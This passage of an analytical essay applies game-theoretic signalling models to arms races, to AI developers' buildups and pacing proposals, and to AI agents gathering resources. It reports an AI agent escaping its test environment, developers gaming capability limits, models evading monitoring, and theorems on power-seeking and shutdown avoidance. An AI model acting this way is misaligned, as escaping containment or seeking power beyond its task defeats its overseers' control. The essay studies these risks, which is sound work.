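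Each player knew their own type and the probability that the other player was a security seeker, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. They also knew the stakes of the first round, which were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times those of the second. After the first round, they saw the other player's move, guessed the other player's type for a 50-cent prize, and said how confident they were in the guess. They then played the second round.

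The table shows the stakes at which Kydd's model predicts each kind of first-round behavior.

| Trust (t) | Security seekers hold back, greedy types sometimes do | Both types hold back | Only security seekers hold back | Both types arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | None | 0.8, 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | None | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 1, 2 | None |
| 2/3 | None | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 2 | None |

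In 14 of the 18 combinations, every pair of security seekers should have cooperated in the second round. Yoder and Haynes chose such favorable conditions because a theory that fails under them is unlikely to explain how governments behave. They had earlier tried the game with t at 1/3 only, and cooperation was so rare that they added the two higher levels.

The players' behavior changed with the stakes much as Kydd's theory implies. Security seekers held back about equally often at stakes of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, then less often as the stakes rose further. Greedy players already held back much less often at 0.4 than at 0.2. As a result, security seekers made up less than 60% of the players who held back at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If the three levels of trust came up equally often, half of all players were security seekers, which would make them at most 1.5 times as likely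 as greedy players to hold back at the lowest stakes and more than five times as likely at the highest.

Players' trust in a rival rose more when the rival held back at high stakes than at low stakes. Pairs of security seekers cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, since restraint proved little at low stakes and few players would risk it at high stakes.

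Cooperation was far less common than the model predicts. Across all levels of trust, pairs of security seekers cooperated most often at stakes of 0.6, at a rate of just over 40%. Even when the level of trust (t) was 2/3, their cooperation rate peaked at 54%, at stakes of 1, where the model predicts 100%.

When t was 1/3, between 60% and 80% of these pairs failed to cooperate even at stakes between 0.4 and 1. Kydd's theory can explain part of this failure. At stakes of 0.4, his model has an equilibrium in which greedy types sometimes imitate security seekers, and about 64% of pairs of security seekers fail to cooperate. The predicted figure is only 19% at 0.6 and zero at 0.8 and 1, so the results clearly contradict the model at the higher stakes.

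Yoder and Haynes conclude that Kydd was right about how costly restraint conveys information but too optimistic in claiming that security seekers can reassure each other no matter how little trust they start with. They add that the lower success rate at low trust does not refute his logic, because the range of stakes suitable for reassurance narrows as trust falls. The experiment did not test very low trust, where players would presumably have done even worse.

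### Players who expected the worst

Some of the failure to cooperate could have been sensible, since a player who expects others to arm by mistake or out of fear has good reason to arm too. Yoder and Haynes therefore worked out when holding back would have earned a security seeker more than arming, given how the other players actually behaved. Even in those conditions, security seekers armed 43.4% of the time. For example, with t at 2/3 and stakes of 0.6, a security seeker could expect to earn $0.91 over the game by holding back in the first round and $0.65 by arming.

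The players who armed against their own interest also drew more pessimistic conclusions from the other player's behavior. Their trust rose by an average of 0.189 when the other player held back, compared with 0.254 among security seekers who had held back themselves. They guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had held back. Yoder and Haynes see this as limited support for offensive realism as a description of how some people think, but they reject it as a theory of what rational states must do, because many players in the same position took the risk of holding back.

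The reason players armed is uncertain. They reported their beliefs after making their first move, so some who had armed may have thought badly of the other player to justify their choice. Others may have armed because they disliked risk. Confusion about the rules is a less likely explanation, because behavior changed little as players gained experience.

The experiment's subjects were undergraduates rather than government officials, which matters more for some of the results than for others. Yoder and Haynes argue that if officials reason more carefully than students, they should respond to the stakes at least as much as the students did, and their cooperation rates might come closer to the theory's predictions. But officials could also do worse, because a government has to estimate its rival's type from incomplete reports and may lose a war if it is wrong. The students knew the exact value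 of t, saw every move without error and played for a few dollars at a time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can follow the logic of costly restraint and that many will not act on it, but it cannot reliably show how often two peaceful governments would fail to reassure each other.

### How hawks and doves read the same concession

Experimenters can give all their players the same initial trust, but real observers start with different beliefs. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear program. The people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to revise their beliefs, so a costly signal meant to reassure Americans pushed their opinions further apart.

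Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated skepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's general outlook and dismiss evidence that does not. Some polarization could occur without this bias, as it does in Kydd's spiral game. Suppose a dove puts the probability that a rival is a security seeker at 0.6, a hawk puts it at 0.2, and both think a security seeker is twice as likely as a greedy state to sign a certain treaty. If the rival signs, the dove's estimate should rise to 0.75 and the hawk's to 0.33. The gap between them grows only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.42.

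If the hawk instead thinks a security seeker is only 1.1 times as likely as a greedy state to sign, the hawk's trust rises to just 0.22 and the gap grows to 0.53. The hawk may hold this view because of motivated skepticism, or because the treaty offers rewards that a greedy state would also want. Disagreement about what a signal means can therefore divide observers much more than their different initial beliefs do, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the disagreement is reasonable.

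Either way, the result makes reassurance harder, because Kydd's security seeker assumes its rival will understand what its first step means. If hawks govern the rival, they may explain away a concession that would have convinced doves, who were less worried to begin with. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a government needs to know the outlook of the people it is trying to convince. But their respondents were ordinary citizens, and the officials who judge a rival's arms have more information and different responsibilities.

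### What leaders and intelligence services look at

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines how officials judged a rival's intentions in three cases: American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter, American views of it in President Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to see what evidence officials cited and whether their views changed when that evidence did.

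Civilian leaders did not treat the rival's buildup as their main evidence of its aims in any of the three cases, but intelligence services relied on it heavily. Yarhi-Milo attributes the difference partly to expertise, since these services spend much of their effort counting weapons and tend to judge intentions by what they know best. Leaders pay more attention to behavior that fits their own theories and to vivid personal experience, such as a meeting with the rival's leader.

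Under Carter, American officials agreed that Soviet forces were growing. By 1980 or 1981, the Soviet Union would be able to destroy about four-fifths of the silos that held America's Minuteman missiles. In February 1978, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant, but the table did not mention military capabilities. Brzezinski drew his conclusions mainly from Soviet interventions in Africa, which he came to see as part of a larger design. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, who had a more favorable view of the Soviet Union from the start, thought Moscow was only taking opportunities as they arose.

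The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed Carter's mind but not Vance's. Carter had met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev six months earlier and believed they had reached an understanding. He took Brezhnev's justification for the invasion as an insult to his intelligence. Vance saw the invasion as a departure from past Soviet behavior and thought its main motive was defensive.

In their estimates from those years, American intelligence agencies hardly mentioned such actions when they discussed Soviet aims. They predicted that Soviet policy would become more assertive as the military balance shifted in Moscow's favor, and the agencies that rated Soviet forces most highly also expected the most aggression. This inference differs from the one in Kydd's spiral game. An analyst can predict that a stronger rival will take more risks without raising q, because strength gives a greedy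 state more opportunities whether or not the analyst already knew it was greedy.

Reagan's second term is harder to reconcile with the view that leaders judge intentions by weapons. The American defense establishment believed that Soviet military power was still growing, but by mid-1988 Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had decided that Soviet aims had changed. They cited the start of the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Mikhail Gorbachev's plans for competitive elections and an independent judiciary. Reagan also relied on his impressions of Gorbachev from four summit meetings. Gorbachev announced large cuts to Soviet conventional forces only in December 1988, after Reagan had changed his mind.

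Gorbachev's acceptance of American terms for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles contributed to Reagan's reassessment of the Soviet Union in 1987, before the treaty had removed any missiles. But Caspar Weinberger, secretary of defense until late that year, wrote in 1990 that neither the treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive aims. Intelligence estimates throughout 1987 and 1988 treated Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics to gain time and weaken support for Western arms programs.

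In the 1930s, British leaders relied on personal impressions, with much worse results. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler three times in September 1938 and came away thinking he was "a man who could be relied upon". Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had reached the opposite conclusion by 1934, largely from Hitler's writings and speeches and the militarization of German society. Both men used evidence that counts as cheap talk in signalling models, but Vansittart relied on what Hitler had told Germans, while Chamberlain trusted promises Hitler had made to him.

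Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote in July 1937 that he would doubt that Germany had aggressive aims towards Britain until it went back on the naval agreement of 1935. Even a greedy Germany could easily pass this test by keeping to the agreement for years while building up its army and air force. Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in March 1939 and renounced the naval agreement only the following month.

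Britain's Chiefs of Staff judged the danger of war mainly by when Germany would be ready to fight one. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready before January 1942. In November, the British military attaché in Berlin put the likely date at autumn 1939, when he expected the German army to be at its most efficient. The Chiefs focused on armaments partly because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence.

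### Whether leaders were wrong to discount the weapons

In arms-race models, a leader can be right to ignore a buildup and look for other evidence if security seekers and greedy states would both have built the same weapons. Reagan liked to say that nations arm because they mistrust each other, rather than mistrusting each other because they are armed. A leader who believes this has good reason to give more weight to withdrawals and political reforms than to missile counts.

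The intelligence services' method can also be circular, a flaw that more data would not remove. Yarhi-Milo found that analysts sometimes assumed certain Soviet intentions when they estimated future Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions. The estimates would then seem to confirm any initial bias. American intelligence overestimated Soviet strategic forces in the 1980s, and this contributed to its exaggerated view of Soviet hostility.

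The trust that leaders placed in private assurances is harder to reconcile with the models. In the models, such assurances are worthless as evidence when aggressive and defensive states both have reason to give them, yet Chamberlain gave them more weight than Hitler's record of broken promises. Officials in the same government also disagreed about what costly actions meant, as Vance and Carter did over Afghanistan and Weinberger and Reagan did over Gorbachev. Different prior beliefs can explain some disagreement among Bayesian observers, but Yarhi-Milo argues that Weinberger and Vance did not revise their views at all.

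Yarhi-Milo does not try to establish whose judgments were correct, so her study cannot show whether weapons or meetings are the better guide to a rival's aims. Her three cases all concern Western democracies assessing authoritarian rivals. They still make it doubtful that a government can reassure a rival's leaders by arms cuts alone, because the rival's intelligence service will probably notice the cuts but its leaders may be paying attention to something else.

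### Military moves behind threats

A rival may also respond to a buildup without changing its view of the other state's motives. In *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, Post and Sechser used new data on coercive threats in international crises to find out why mobilizing forces might make a compellent threat more effective. Such threats demand that the target change what it is doing. One explanation is political, since a leader who mobilizes in public would lose reputation by backing down. Another is that mobilization shifts the balance of power.

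Post and Sechser found that mobilization made these threats more effective, probably by changing the local military balance. Their result fits one half of Slantchev's account, in which troops make a threat believable because they make victory more likely. Suppose that in his model the prize is worth 0.5 to the challenger and war would cost it 0.35. With an even chance of winning, the challenger would not attack, because its expected gain before the cost of war is only 0.25. If mobilization raises its chance to 80%, the expected gain rises to 0.40 and it would attack. A target that already knew how much the challenger valued the prize would then have good reason to give way, although it had learned nothing new about what the challenger wanted.

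A successful threat is weak evidence that the target now sees the challenger as more determined, and even weaker evidence that it sees the challenger as greedy. Governments also choose when to mobilize. If they mostly mobilize in disputes they expect to win, that choice may explain some of mobilization's apparent effect.

### Do arms races end in war?

If buildups usually led to war, an observer might think it safe to treat them as a sign of aggressive aims. Political scientists have argued about whether buildups usually lead to war since Wallace (1979) published *Arms Races and Escalation*, a study of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Diehl (1983) reexamined the question in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* and found a much weaker connection than Wallace had.

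| | Disputes with an arms race | Of these, became wars | Disputes without one | Of these, became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

Wallace and Diehl counted both arms races and wars differently. Wallace multiplied the growth rates of the two states' military spending, so a very fast buildup by one could count as a race even if the other's spending rose slowly. Diehl required both states to raise their spending by about 8% a year or more over the three years before the dispute. Wallace also counted each pair of opponents separately, so most of his 26 wars were parts of the two world wars. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because Germany's wars with Britain, France and Russia in 1914 were not independent tests of the theory. Diehl combined such cases, but this left him with only three wars that followed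 an arms race, too few to rule out chance.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, reexamined the disagreement and reached a conclusion closer to Wallace's. She found that disputes between great powers were more likely to become wars when both sides were building up their forces, although nuclear weapons made escalation less likely. Results also depend on how long after a dispute researchers look for a war. If they record only whether each dispute turned into a war, they will count the Agadir crisis of 1911 as peaceful, although France and Germany were at war three years later.

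These comparisons also share a selection problem because they include only states that already have a serious dispute. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 do not, and that fear of a well-armed opponent prevents most minor quarrels among those that race. The racing pairs have 20 disputes, of which 10 become wars, while the other pairs have 60 disputes, of which 12 become wars. A study of disputes would find that war was 2.5 times as likely after a race (50% against 20%), even though the racing pairs fought fewer wars. The bias could run the other way if arms races cause disputes that would not otherwise have happened.

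States may also arm because they expect a war. A quarrel over territory could then cause both the arms race and the war, and a treaty that stopped the race might do nothing to prevent the war.

Even a perfect correlation between arms races and war would not show that the states that armed were greedy. In the earlier example of Kydd's spiral game, one state in ten is greedy and one private message in five is wrong. Every pair in which both states build goes to war, compared with about 4% of other pairs, a contrast even sharper than Wallace's. But only about 44% of the states in these arms races are greedy. The rest are security seekers, most of whom rightly feared a greedy rival.

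To use past wars as evidence of motives, a researcher would have to record which state built up first, which attacked and what each wanted. Wallace's index omits this information because it multiplies two growth rates, and the product is the same whichever state started the race.

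## What governments and AI developers infer from each other's AI buildups

Governments and companies are building data centers, buying chips for them and training stronger AI models, and each has to guess what the others want them for. States can still be greedy or security seekers. Developers, the companies that train the models, can be ambitious or cautious. An ambitious developer would use a lead to dominate its rivals and prefers winning a race to mutual restraint, while a cautious one builds mainly because it fears what others would do with a lead. For companies, q is the probability that a developer is ambitious.

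### The same data centers for every purpose

Expected profits alone could explain much of the buildup. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the AI developer Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company that believed this figure would want as many chips as it could get, whatever its other aims. Defense also requires the same equipment as attack, because a model that finds weaknesses in a government's own networks can also find them in an enemy's. If ambitious developers expand with probability 0.99 and cautious ones with probability 0.95, an expansion raises q only from 0.30 to 0.31, which is close to pooling.

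A cautious developer may even want to be first, for reasons that an ambitious developer could also give. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He also argues that a leading company can do more to draw others towards safer practices, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

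Observers may also misjudge whose aims a buildup reflects. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that companies lead much of the innovation in AI and that their motives may differ from their home state's. Foreign governments do not always distinguish between the two. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

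A government can buy what its companies invent, so observers have some reason to consider commercial AI buildups when judging a rival government's aims. But an observer who treats a commercial data center as a government's choice makes the same kind of error as a Soviet analyst who took the American missiles in Turkey as evidence of Kennedy's wishes.

### Choices that might separate the types

When weapons could serve either attack or defense, Jervis proposed looking for purchases that a state seeking only security could do without. By this test, military use of AI in general is weak evidence of aggressive aims. The US Defense Department has awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but any government that expected its rivals to use AI in war would probably do something similar.

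The kind of weapon a state builds may reveal more about its aims. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. For example, a missile might disable itself on crossing into an adversary's airspace. A state that seeks only security would lose less than a greedy state by accepting such limits. Rivals would still have to check that nobody could remove the limits and that the state was not building unrestricted weapons elsewhere.

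Secrecy is ambiguous for much the same reason that Britain's and Iraq's resistance to inspectors was. A developer that hides its methods may only want to stop others from copying them. Openness can cause alarm too. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could give Congress fuller reports on secret weapons programs that use AI, but warn that others might take the change as a sign that such weapons were coming. A rival could then think the United States less likely to be greedy (a lower q) and still feel less safe.

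How a state handles a dangerous discovery is probably better evidence. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen 2026) reports Anthropic's November 2026 disclosure that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but a more practical one would be valuable to a state trying to read its rivals' secrets, and publishing it would destroy much of that value. Suppose a greedy government would allow publication with probability 0.2 and a security seeker with probability 0.6. Publication would then lower q, the probability that the government is greedy, from 0.30 to about 0.13, and silence would raise it to 0.46. Anthropic's disclosure is weaker evidence about the United States, because it came from a company rather than the government, and the company gains publicity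 from such findings.

Official statements are weaker evidence of a government's aims. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 made unchallenged technological dominance a national goal. Days later, the Chinese premier Li Qiang warned against AI being limited to a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organization for cooperation. A security seeker may believe that only dominance will keep it safe, and a country that is behind has reason to recommend sharing AI, whatever its aims. The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Security seekers and aggressive states both want to avoid accidents, so agreeing to a hotline reveals little about either government's aims.

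### CSET on costly signals

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends that governments make their aims credible through costly signals, which it defines as pledges or commitments that will bring a policymaker political, reputational or monetary losses if broken. The underlying study examined signals between major powers about military AI, American signals about democratic uses of AI, and companies' signals when releasing language models.

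Based on these cases, CSET cautions that not every signal is intentional, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments or from companies in other countries. It also warns that transparency can conflict with privacy and security, and that a government has to decide whether, how and through which channels to reveal what it can do. CSET finds that public and private actors can send a powerful signal by acting together. A joint commitment leaves less doubt about whether a company speaks for its government, which makes it easier to judge whose aims a buildup reflects.

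The full study, published in 2023, uses Anthropic as an example of costly restraint by a company. Anthropic delayed the release of Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. According to the study, this was a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid a rush in which companies cut corners.

Unlike CSET's definition, the models in earlier sections also test whether a signal burdens one type more than the other. The delay partly passes this test, because an ambitious developer would have valued the early customers more. But an ambitious developer that was also patient might have waited too, if it expected a reputation for caution to attract staff and investors. Karpf judged in September 2026 that Anthropic was winning the AI race, so the delay did not prevent it from taking the lead.

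### When a greedy state will pay more to look peaceful

Patell and Guest test this point in a formal model with private motives. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and is either restrained, like a security seeker, or aggressive, like a greedy state. It first sends a costly signal, and its rival then either starts a preventive war or waits. If the rival waits, the leading state gains the advantage and decides whether to use it to crush the rival.

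In this illustrative example, a preventive war lowers each side's payoff by 20, and being crushed lowers the rival's by 100. Crushing the rival is worth 50 to a greedy leader and nothing to a security seeker. Without any signal, the rival attacks if q is above 0.2, because 100q is then greater than 20. The table shows what happens with the four kinds of signal that Patell and Guest consider.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Most a security seeker would pay | Most a greedy state would pay to imitate it |
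|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | 20 | 70 |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | 20 | 70 |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it crushes the rival | No limit | No limit |
| Reducible | At once, with a refund if it leaves the rival alone | No limit | No limit |

A security seeker will spend up to 20 to avoid a war that costs 20, but a greedy state will spend up to 70 because peace also gives it the chance to gain 50. A greedy state would therefore pay any sunk cost that a security seeker would. In Kydd's reassurance game, restraint could separate the types because a greedy state had to give up an immediate chance to exploit its rival. Here it gives up only money and keeps its chance to gain 50.

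If crushing the rival would bring a penalty of 50 or more, even a greedy state gains nothing by it. Both types then promise restraint and keep the promise, so the rival is safe although q has not changed. Patell and Guest find that penalties and refundable costs can also reveal a state's type, but only if the greedy state fears leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because its rival might catch up, at least as much as it fears a preventive war. With a penalty of 70 or more, such a state would rather fight at once than promise restraint.

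A dominant state would be hard to penalize for breaking a promise, because voters may not punish a leader for breaking one to an enemy, and other countries may no longer be able to. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American AI chips in another country. The United States could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. An aggressive United States might take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike two targets at once. Giving Congress more control over war could also help if the law were worded carefully. A 2014 bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an automated first strike.

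They also consider a state whose motives change after it signals. In this example, if a security seeker has more than a 20% chance of turning greedy, the rival attacks even after a signal proving that the state was a security seeker when it sent it. This threshold applies only when the rival's reassurance depends on the state's motives. A penalty large enough to stop a greedy state would also stop one that became greedy later, unless it became too greedy for the penalty to stop it.

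The model takes it for granted that the leading state will gain its advantage, so it cannot show what the buildup itself reveals.

### Sabotage without knowing the motive

A government that cannot tell whether a rival's aims are aggressive or defensive may still decide to stop the rival's buildup. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states should treat a rival's bid for sole dominance in AI as a threat to their security and be ready to sabotage it, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks on model training to physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and expect the threat of sabotage to discourage such bids.

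The model above helps explain why this argument depends so little on information about motives. Suppose that sabotage always works and that the rival loses only 2 by using it, compared with 20 for a preventive war. The rival should then act whenever q is above 0.02. Few governments trust each other enough to put q that low, so nearly every serious bid would provoke sabotage, whether it came from a greedy state or a security seeker. Cheap arms had a similar effect on security seekers in Fearon's model.

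Critics question whether AI could give a state that kind of dominance. Patell and Guest cite several researchers who argue that, to dominate, the leading state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a bearable level, which would require meeting demanding technical conditions. Other researchers they cite think AI could cause a major war but probably won't. Patell and Guest themselves object that a later article by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja dismisses trust between rivals without considering whether a state could build it by showing restraint.

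They add that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to destroy other countries. In the example, if the rival puts these probabilities at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, and treats them as independent, its chance of being destroyed is 0.045 and its expected loss is 4.5. This is less than the loss of 20 from going to war but more than the loss of 2 from sabotage, so sabotage is worthwhile and war is not. If restraint lowered the last probability to 0.1, the expected loss would fall to 1.5 and sabotage would no longer be worthwhile, so even modest reassurance could protect a data center.

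The threat of sabotage also makes buildups harder to interpret. A security seeker that expected an attack would move its data centers underground and hide their locations, but so would a greedy state preparing a bid for dominance.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

On November 30, 2026, Amodei and two founders of OpenAI published plans to slow down the most advanced AI. Amodei outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators inside the companies, but he rejects a general pause. VandeHei and Allen report that the law would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that Amodei suggested letting the government block training or releases.

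An ambitious developer would give up little by making this proposal. It binds nobody until Congress acts, and afterwards it would bind domestic rivals too. A developer that was four months ahead would still be four months ahead if everyone had to wait the same time. It might lose some of its lead over foreign developers, but Amodei also wants to keep the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. The developer would lose more by waiting if it expected to extend its lead by having each model build a better one.

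David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones cannot. For example, rules that cost $100 million a year would take 0.2% of a company's revenue if it earned $50 billion, but 20% if it earned $500 million.

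The argument is stronger against rules that cover every model than against a law that covers only the most advanced ones. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that users can download and modify.

Even if Sacks is right about who would benefit, his argument does not show that Amodei is insincere, because both types of developer would have reason to ask for such rules. The request should therefore barely change q. How an observer interprets the request also depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Someone who thinks the danger is small will find it hard to explain a company's request for limits except by self-interest.

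Other critics want regulation but don't trust AI companies to write it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. One can hold this position without judging the companies' motives, just as states can rely on a well-monitored treaty without trusting each other.

In September, Sacks had made a different objection, that developers did not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). In signalling terms, he was asking for a costly act instead of talk. But a cautious developer that expected others to race ahead might refuse to slow down alone, as a state with Stag Hunt preferences would, and its refusal would look the same as an ambitious developer's excuse.

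### What voluntary restraint costs

Some developers have slowed down. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of its belief in his principles, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. VandeHei and Allen report that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. Parekh (2026) says in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that the company already applies a 14-day version of the proposed speed limit on AI that builds the next AI. Fourteen days is about a sixth to a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to impose.

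Kydd's reassurance game gives a rough idea of how small these steps are. If the main exchange is a one-year slowdown by all developers, a six-week delay has stakes, s, of about 0.12. With Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, this delay separates the types only if trust, t, is between about 0.05 and 0.06. At a trust of 0.3, an ambitious developer would at least sometimes imitate any delay shorter than about 31 weeks. The comparison is loose because developers do not face those exact payoffs, but it shows why a short delay by a fairly trusted company proves little.

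Restraint can also benefit the developer that practices it. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company adopts a responsible practice, recruits people who value it and asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect among customers and the media. If he is right, this is a good way to spread safe practices, but the practices become weaker evidence of motive, because even an ambitious developer would adopt them to attract staff.

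OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its closed test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But an ambitious developer would also have needed to repair its containment, because an uncontrolled model threatens the developer's own plans.

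### OpenAI's proposed limit and Kaplan's reply

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that shared rules are needed to keep cautious developers from falling behind.

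Endorsing the plan would commit a developer to even less than endorsing Amodei's, so it is a weaker signal. Constantin points out that the plan does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. An ambitious developer could endorse it and argue about these points later.

OpenAI did take a related step that put it at some disadvantage. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and published the company's own scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, then published its scores too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026)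 calls this responding in kind, which resembles the first moves of tit-for-tat. The exchange shows that the two companies can reciprocate, but the stakes are small compared with stopping a training run.

Kaplan also explains that perplexity alone would make a poor limit because it measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored almost the same on the first stage, but Anthropic rated their overall abilities at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 did better than o3 on the first stage but had a lower overall rating, 137 against 149. A limit based on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

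Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their scores look worse without weakening their models, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think developers could game the measure, although they think a limit would do some good. They suggest that a developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would score badly on ordinary text.

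These objections affect what a limit reveals about motives as well as how safe it makes anyone. If developers can easily evade a limit, ambitious and cautious ones will both accept it, just as greedy states and security seekers both sign a treaty with weak inspection. Even honest compliance might slow a developer less than it seems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress. The estimate comes from models that anyone can download, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to leading companies' private models.

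*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that a signal works only if the community accepts its intended meaning. Kaplan's proposal could bring developers closer to a shared meaning. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on these would be harder to get around and would restrict what an ambitious developer most wants. But Kaplan's criticism is not evidence of caution, since an ambitious developer would also have reason to criticize a rival's limit.

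Admitting outside evaluators may be the most informative step taken so far. Amodei says that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and has begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access. A developer with reckless plans has more to lose from such access than a cautious one, although both risk exposing trade secrets, just as states risk exposing secrets when they admit inspectors. The evidence would be stronger if the evaluators could publish their findings and the company could not dismiss them for it.

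## What an AI agent's gathering of resources shows about its aims

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code, renting computers or sending messages. When developers find that an agent has acquired more computing power or access than they expected, they are in much the same position as a government watching a rival build warships. They may know exactly what the agent has gathered but not why.

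A misaligned agent is the counterpart of a greedy state. It has a goal its developers would reject, and it would use spare resources to pursue that goal. An aligned agent gathers resources only to do its work. For AI agents, q is the probability that the agent is misaligned.

### Why very different goals may call for the same resources

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to seek resources whatever their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. Staying in operation, keeping options open and acquiring resources all help with almost any goal, so Bostrom expected many kinds of intelligent agent to pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Mearsheimer similarly argues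 that even great powers that want only to survive will seek power.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the thesis into a theorem. Their agent moves among a finite number of states of the world. A reward function, which represents its goal, gives each state a value, and the agent always acts in the best possible way for that goal. Let R(s) be the reward in state s, V(s) the most reward the agent can collect over time starting from s, and γ the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. The power of s is the average, over many possible reward functions, of

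(1 − γ)/γ × (V(s) − R(s)).

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the first factor keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent permanently shut down has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the one state it is stuck in. An agent that can choose freely between two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

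The theorem compares choices by counting how many arrangements of rewards favor each one. Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 are assigned to them in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so the agent does best by staying active in the other 18. More generally, if one choice offers a copy of every outcome another offers, and perhaps more, at least as many arrangements favor the first choice as favor the second.

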